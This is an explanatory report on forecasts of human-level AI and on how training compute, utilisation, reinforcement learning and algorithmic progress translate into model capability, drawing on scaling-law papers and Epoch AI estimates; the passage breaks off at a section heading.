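Brains are slower than computers at carrying out steps in sequence. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything we perceive at a glance must take no more than about 100 steps in a row. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that one fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking each task in turn, but that the slow ones can't always replace the fast one when steps must be done in order. He concludes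 that a well-designed machine could match a person with fewer operations than a brain uses.

Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that a chip's clock rate doesn't show how fast an AI thinks, because a chip does hardly anything useful in one cycle. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles, and one big enough to use the chip well takes at least 100 microseconds. He therefore rejects the estimate that machines think 10 million times as fast as we do, which some people get by dividing a chip's clock rate of about a billion cycles a second by a neuron's 100 firings a second.

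A large language model might have 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each that have to happen in order:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That limits each stream of text to 50 tokens a second, however many streams the chip handles at once. Erdil adds that a brain with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do enough arithmetic to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He doesn't think the models of the time thought faster than people in any meaningful sense.

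The 50-token limit comes from requiring that the chip be well used, so it is not a hard ceiling. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. In practice, reading the parameters from memory would slow this down unless many chips shared the work.

One objection to Erdil's post came from an engineer who works on AI chips, who proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier. Such a machine might run a million times as fast as a brain, but a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. Erdil replied that signals would take too long to cross a much larger version. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, it would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light alone would limit a single clock to around 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer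 answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips with optical links, but agreed that slower, shared hardware makes more money. The design may be possible in principle, but existing fleets don't give each connection its own multiplier.

Another commenter pointed out that neurons' firing rates don't measure the speed of thought either, since any useful thought takes many firings. The same person calculated that 50 tokens a second comes to 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes. Erdil objected that this ignores quality, since a system that produced random tokens would be even faster. Code-writing models have improved a lot since then, which helps the commenter's case.

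The most sensible way to compare a person with a machine is by the time each takes to finish a task that both can do, and this doesn't always favour the machine. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue played chess about as well as the world champion, but it needed a supercomputer. Erdil says an ordinary computer would have needed vastly more time per move than its human opponent to match that level.

### Forecasts from Moravec to Cotra

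The earliest of these forecasts got the hardware wrong too. In the 1970s, Moravec estimated that matching a brain would take about 10¹² operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his look back at those years, he recalls that the cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade and that he imagined wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in ten years and that machines might equal people by the next decade. Nobody funded such an effort, and AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million operations a second for another 15 years.

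His later hardware dates were much more accurate. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he raised the requirement to 10¹³ and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010. Yudkowsky says this happened in 2008, though the fastest machines had passed 10¹³ by October 2005, when Bostrom records one at 2.6 × 10¹⁴. In 1998, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough power, which he put at 10¹⁴ instructions a second, in the 2020s. A gaming graphics card now has roughly that much.

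Bostrom gave separate dates for hardware and software. He estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. They reached them in 2005 and 2018. He thought ordinary AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for machines of that size.

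For software, Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for others to imitate them in a computer. That didn't happen. The hardware developed as he expected, but the 2012 breakthrough in image-recognition software came from training large networks with backpropagation, which works backwards through a model to adjust its parameters. Bostrom had largely ruled out this method, writing that it didn't scale well beyond a few thousand neurons.

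He was also wrong about memory. He assumed that computers would continue to have roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second, so speed would be the bottleneck. An H100 has one byte for every 25,000 operations per second.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was less accurate about hardware. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. That much computing takes ten H100s at their 8-bit peak, which cost far more than $1,000. His prediction of human-level AI in 2029 can't be tested yet.

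| Forecast | Operations per second | Hardware date | AI date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10¹² | about 1988 | perhaps the 1980s | Both wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | before 2010, for $10 million | within 50 years | Hardware right, AI open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, in cheap machines | in step with hardware | Hardware about right |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024 | software perhaps by 2012 | Hardware right, software wrong |
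| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023, for $1,000 | 2029 | Hardware late, AI open |
| Cotra, 2020 | (estimated training compute) | same as AI date | 50% by 2052 | Growth faster than assumed |

Several of these AI dates are hard to judge right or wrong. In his abstract, Bostrom offered "the case for" superhuman AI by about 2033, but in 2008 he explained that he also saw a case against it and put the probability below 50 per cent. Yudkowsky reads the 2010 date in Moravec's 1988 prediction as a date for AI, while others read it as a date for the hardware only.

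Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. She took a weighted average of several guesses about the training compute required, including the lifetime figure and the computation done by evolution. Then she estimated when someone could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

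*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on the same blog in early 2026, revisits her report using John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close. But she expected effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and by Crox's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which she had assumed would improve by about 30 per cent a year, while the measured rate was 200 per cent. She had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model.

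Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal over such distances. Suppose AI has to cross 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, roughly the span discussed in the retrospective. This takes almost 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and under 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. By comparison, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster.

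Cotra's choice of anchors made less difference than her critics expected. The high and low anchors largely cancelled out, and the model gives almost the same date using only the anchor based on the human brain and tasks that last hours to days.

### Yudkowsky's objection

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary conversation, written by Yudkowsky, in which he argues with Moravec, with a forecaster from 2006 and with Open Philanthropy. He thinks they all made the same mistake. In his view, when AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. We know how to plot only the first on a graph. Studying the brain doesn't help with the other two, he argues, because it tells us only what evolution's very different methods required.

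He illustrates this with electricity. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The comparison is obviously worthless because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. He says that brains and AI systems also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

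The analogy is a good argument against anyone who treats the brain's figure as the most likely requirement for AI. It is weaker against someone who claims only that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, because that person need not believe the first AI will use that amount, and because FLOP/s, unlike watts, measures how much calculation a machine can do, whatever the program.

Yudkowsky also argues that forecasts based on today's methods tend to come out too late, because the computing needed to build a mind falls as knowledge accumulates. He rejects the reply that Cotra had already allowed for this by assuming that algorithms improve at a steady rate. If progress since 2006 had only reduced the computing needed by a fixed factor of about 50, he says, researchers could have matched any AI of 2021 using 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing, which he finds absurd.

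Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra never assumed today's methods would produce transformative AI. He argues that by the time developers can afford one expensive route to it, someone will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one, so the cost of the expensive route gives a rough latest date for transformative AI. He makes the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

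That works only if the route that uses more computing would eventually succeed, and the two men disagree about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up version of the exact GPT design would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design, with decades of further work, would probably be enough. Later models have gone well past GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky, though their developers also changed the design and the training. As an example of the kind of change he meant, Yudkowsky gave models made of many smaller "experts", which he didn't expect to matter much. He was wrong about the example, since such models are now common, but it fits his general point that methods needing less computing keep appearing.

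He also teased Open Philanthropy with Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. He counted his own teenage prediction of runaway self-improving AI by 2020 among the failures. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely. He had used Cotra's report to reach a median 40 years away, and he knew people who had used it to reach 15 or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast that AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, he said, that forecast was impressive, because most people in 1988 would have told you to ignore the subject.

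The 2026 retrospective partly supports both Cotra and Yudkowsky. It finds no change since 2021, including the move to longer reasoning around 2024, big enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. Computing and better algorithms have improved AI much as Cotra assumed, only faster. But Yudkowsky had said that AI would come sooner than the 2050s, either because current methods would succeed early or because someone would find better ones, and its author thinks the first is happening.

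Crox found that a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of 2030 when it uses the measured growth rates. The retrospective presents this as a success for the method, but it is a limited one, because Crox had data that nobody had in 2020 and the forecast hasn't come true yet. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that people can always find a trend that fits once they know what happened.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a more practical criticism two years after Cotra's report. He argued that the report treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single numbers when it should have used ranges. Ranges would have given more weight to early dates and might have helped her see which number needed the most work.

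The argument has since moved on to how the forecasts affected funding. In his December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky invited people to refute his belief that Open Philanthropy had promoted bad timelines over saner ones and had let the bad ones guide its grants. One commenter recalled that, of three Open Philanthropy reports, only Cotra's had a median about 30 years away, while one gave a much later date and another a much earlier one. The commenter doubted that the dates had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders tend to plan for the case in which AI comes soon, when their money can make the most difference.

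## How reliably does more compute produce more capability?

Forecasts like Cotra's assume that more training compute makes AI systems more capable at a rate people can extrapolate. This holds over many orders of magnitude of compute for one narrow skill, predicting the next token of a text. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the error that training could still remove. Scores on tests of ability also rise with compute, but less evenly. Since late 2024, some of the largest gains have come from using compute in new ways.

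### Two sets of scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that if a developer always chose the best model size for the budget,

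loss ∝ compute^−0.05

so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered little: the ratio of its width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect. A model's loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in step with its loss on text like its training data.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers took a similar approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

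This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues relied on.

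Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher used. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
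| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG on three of four common-sense tests, although MT-NLG's training took almost 50 per cent more compute by the usual formula. This was only one comparison between two large models, and Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of training text. But the gain was large, and Chinchilla needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

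### The formula and its refit

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. These two terms make up the reducible error.

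By the formula, limited size adds 0.05 to Gopher's error and limited text adds 0.22, so lack of text accounted for about four-fifths of its reducible error. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.09 and 0.14. Chinchilla's smaller size therefore raises the error by 0.04 compared with Gopher, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.08.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the constants. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed it for 240 training runs from the position and colour of each dot in a published graph.

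| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The original constants fitted the recovered data badly. They also implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that the fit was poor because their fitting program had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which noticeably worsened its predictions. With the new constants, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the correction strengthened the practical advice. The individual constants are still uncertain. For example, the standard error of B is more than half its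 value.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice held up when the original method was changed. The formula is less reliable for predictions far beyond the data it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with one in which model size and the amount of training text interact, as they did in Kaplan's. On one large set of runs, Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5 per cent of the variation, but its errors were two to three times as large as the other formula's when predicting the loss of bigger models or longer training. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about how to fit the curve can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers don't report those choices fully.

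### What lost utilisation costs

The formula makes it possible to put a price on wasted computing capacity. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D. If the developer always picks the best balance between size and text,

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Substituting these into the formula shows that both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

reducible error ∝ C^−(αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is −0.155 with the 2022 constants and −0.178 with the refit. (Kaplan's −0.05 isn't comparable, because it describes the total loss and allows for no irreducible part.)

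| Change in useful compute | Reducible error, 2022 constants | Reducible error, refit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 30% lower | 34% lower |
| Half as much | 11% higher | 13% higher |
| A tenth as much | 43% higher | 51% higher |
| A hundredth as much | 2.0 times as high | 2.3 times as high |

If a cluster runs at 3 per cent utilisation instead of 30, the model's reducible error is about one and a half times as high. At xAI's reported 11 per cent instead of 40, reducible error would be 22 to 26 per cent higher. ByteDance's software raised utilisation from 41 to 55 per cent on 12,288 chips. That would lower reducible error by only 4 or 5 per cent, but the same training run finished in three-quarters of the time.

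These changes are even smaller as a share of the total loss, most of which is irreducible. For a model like Chinchilla, halving the compute raises the total loss by only about 1 per cent. But halving the reducible loss takes between 50 and 90 times as much compute.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows how much compute will be lost and chooses the model's size accordingly. If Chinchilla's developer had kept the model the same size and stopped training after 1 per cent of the text, the model's reducible error would have roughly tripled instead of doubling. The calculation also assumes a dense model and a steady supply of new text of the same quality, and it extrapolates to much larger models from a curve fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters.

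A developer can also make up for low utilisation by training for longer, but a model that takes too long to train will have to compete with models started later using better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible training run at about nine months. Training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach nine months around 2027.

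### From lower loss to better abilities

Chinchilla's loss was between 1 and 3 per cent lower than Gopher's by either set of constants. Yet it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on RACE-h, a reading test from school exams. It scored just 1.6 points higher on HellaSwag, where a model chooses a sensible ending to a short description, and no higher on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. It did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

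One reason for this unevenness is that the loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, most of which are irrelevant to any given test. A model can improve its average by predicting names and punctuation better without getting better at logic. Some qualities hardly depend on the loss. For example, Chinchilla's unprompted text was about as likely to be toxic as Gopher's, despite its lower loss.

Tasks with many steps magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that fails at 2 per cent of steps completes the task 13 per cent of the time. Cutting the failure rate to 1 per cent raises that to 37 per cent, and cutting it to half a per cent raises it to 61 per cent. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability. In real tasks, a mistake often doesn't ruin the result, because the model can notice and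 correct it.

### Compute and benchmark scores

Models differ in many ways besides compute, so the clearest comparisons are between models of different sizes that one developer released together. If the models in such a family learned from about the same amount of text, their training compute is proportional to their size. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

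| Family | Smallest and largest | ECI | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba, 2024) | 0.5 and 32 billion | 87.3 to 119.2 | 18 |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 7 and 70 billion | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 8 and 405 billion | 115.4 to 129.0 | 8 |

More compute clearly helps, but the gain from each tenfold increase isn't constant. Within the Qwen family it falls at every step, from 32 points between the two smallest models to about 9 between the two largest. Hoffmann's formula predicts diminishing returns here, because the models grow while the amount of text stays the same. The overall pattern also has exceptions, such as the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which scores a point lower than the 13-billion one. That difference is well within the margin of error, which for some of the smaller models is more than eight points either way.

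*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining compute, the compute used for a model's initial training on text. Meta released the models within eight months, so better methods had little time to affect the results. OpenAI used about ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and GPT-4.5's scores match or exceed what the trend predicts for that increase.

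More training compute explains only part of the improvement in the best models since GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 21 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. At the rates in the table, tripling the compute would have added between 4 and 9 points. The rest must have come from other sources, mainly better algorithms, better data and the newer uses of compute.

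### Compute and the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability in a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Across leading models up to early 2025, this length grew roughly fivefold with each tenfold increase in training compute, based on Epoch AI's compute estimates. For GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, it grew 3.2-fold, and the trend was more consistent.

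This is a much larger gain than the one in loss. If ten times the compute cut a model's failures per step by a third, as it cuts reducible error, the model could complete tasks only about one and a half times as long. Better methods probably explain part of the difference, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks.

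At these rates, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would double task length every seven to ten months. The task length METR measures has grown faster than that since models began reasoning at length before answering. Most of these models have no reliable compute estimates, so nobody can simply extend the earlier trend to include them.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer.

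Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that tripling post-training compute with the new techniques helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. It also cost far less, because post-training was so small to begin with. Tripling a $2 million post-training run costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for a $200 million pretraining run.

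Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. A model that would have cost $202 million to train might then cost $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough illustration based on limited data, and says it varies from test to test.

Pairs of similar models with and without this training suggest a similar saving in compute. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B. The ordinary one scores 139.0 on the ECI and the reasoning one 144.8. DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 model, and R1 scores 6.6 points higher. Judging by the Llama 3.1 family, a developer would have needed five to seven times the pretraining compute to get gains this large. However, some of the gain comes from the extra computation the reasoning models do while answering.

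Further increases in reinforcement learning seem to bring smaller gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this training tenfold every four months. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and scores 4.4 points higher. If o3's reinforcement learning grew at the estimated rate, the tenfold increase added at most about 4 points, since other improvements probably contributed too. That is half the gain from a tenfold increase in model size in the Llama 3.1 family, though o1 was already far stronger than any of those models, and higher scores may be harder to gain.

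Costs that grow tenfold every four months rise from $2 million to $200 million in eight months and to $2 billion in a year. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that this pace could last little more than another year.

### Returns to longer reasoning

A developer can also improve answers by letting a trained model compute for longer on each one. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that do this. On the ECI, the Pro versions of o3 and GPT-5 score less than half a point above the standard ones. The gap is about 2 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and about 3 points for GPT-5.5. Later models may make better use of the extra time, but the margins of error overlap in every pair. Without knowing how much more compute the Pro versions use, one can't calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute.

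A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning on every question. Writing ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times the inference compute. Longer reasoning is therefore attractive for a hard mathematical problem but wasteful for most everyday questions.

Heavy use also changes what size of model is best. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget, and that some developers deliberately train smaller models on far more text to make them cheap to run. Beam was trained on about a thousand tokens per active parameter. According to the refitted formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text. It would take about 30 per cent more compute to train but half as much to run. At the 168 billion tokens a day that DeepSeek's service generated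 in early 2025, the compute saved would offset the extra training compute in about two weeks.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the ECI, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier whole-numbered versions of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before.

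OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in *GPT 4.5*. Many people found the model disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

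Yet GPT-4.5 scored higher on the ECI than any earlier model without long reasoning, 11 points above GPT-4 and 3 points above the updated Claude. That is about what one would expect from ten times the compute, so GPT-4.5 is poor evidence that scaling had stopped working. It was at a disadvantage because reinforcement learning had become a much cheaper way to get similar gains, especially in coding and mathematics.

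That explains why OpenAI didn't need more compute for GPT-5, but not why it didn't apply the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked time, because reinforcement learning at that scale would have required many experiments and a lot of new training material, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

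Chips were also scarce. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern, would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve users and run experiments.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. The final run needed less compute partly because OpenAI had already used compute to find better methods.

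Even so, training compute is a poor predictor of how models built by different methods rank. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that Kimi K2, a July 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Kimi K2 scores 3 points higher, though the margins of error overlap. Under the scaling law, using a hundredth of the compute should have doubled Kimi K2's reducible error, so better algorithms, architecture and data must have compensated.

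### What came after GPT-5

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-5 would be an exception and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that developers would soon exhaust the easy gains from reinforcement learning, while new data centres would give them far more chips.

OpenAI returned to pretraining first. *OpenAI lancia GPT-5.5 "Spud"* (Bai, 2026) describes GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as the company's first model since GPT-4.5 with entirely new pretraining. If so, the 6.5-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 over seven months came without a new pretraining run. GPT-5.5 then added 2.2 points in seven weeks, about what the existing trend of 14 points a year would have produced.

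GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. This supports Epoch AI's prediction, but it doesn't show how much compute the run used. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days and an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwells, the same generation that Reflection AI used for Beam. If each did as much useful work as Beam's, about 470 TFLOP/s, the total would be 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The commenter's comparison with Kimi K2 implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, so the two runs could have used about the same amount of compute. If OpenAI achieved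 twice Beam's rate, Astra's run probably used more.

Astra is much more capable than GPT-4.5, but its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the size of its training run. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the work of making a model do what people intend), but doesn't say how much each contributed. Although the run was OpenAI's largest, Infobae reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on several tests, including one of software engineering and one of formal mathematical proof.

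## How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms?

Better algorithms probably account for about half of the growth in effective compute at the leading developers, and physical compute for the other half. That split is very uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. It also assumes that the two contributions are separate, and recent experiments suggest they aren't.

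In most of these estimates, "algorithms" means everything except the amount of computation, including the design of the network, the training procedure, and usually better data.

### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a year later another developer reaches it with 2 × 10²³. The compute needed has fallen fivefold, so algorithmic progress is 5× a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity. They work out how much of a country's growth comes from extra labour and machinery, and attribute the rest to better technology.

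Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured algorithmic progress in image recognition. They rebuilt 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the performance target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. They might never reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to better algorithms.

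Fitting one formula to many models avoids the choice of a single target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used this approach and found that the compute needed halved about every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.6 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author is Anson Ho of Epoch AI, extended Hoffmann's formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more as time passes:

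L = E + A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase the effective size of the model and its data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms raise effective compute at a rate of g_N + g_D. The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or about 2.7× a year, which most people round to 3×. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. The data cover only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023.

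This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, and the formula can't easily separate the two effects. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that this criticism, from the researcher Parker Whitfill, could be devastating and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with newer data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

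### A newer estimate of sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale, which Epoch AI also uses in rescaled form for its Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same methods and data. Once k is known, any further rise in capability over time counts as algorithmic progress. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models:

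e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

| Family used to find k | k | Algorithmic progress per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The estimate is based on how compute affected just 12 models, four from each of three families. If extra compute helps less, as it seems to in Llama 3.1, the method attributes more of the overall improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differs and are suspicious of the result, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×.

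A simpler comparison supports a rate of several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates a rate of 2× to 5× a year from the way MMLU scores rise with compute. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10×, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. He warns that he might give a different number on another day.

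### Why catching up is faster

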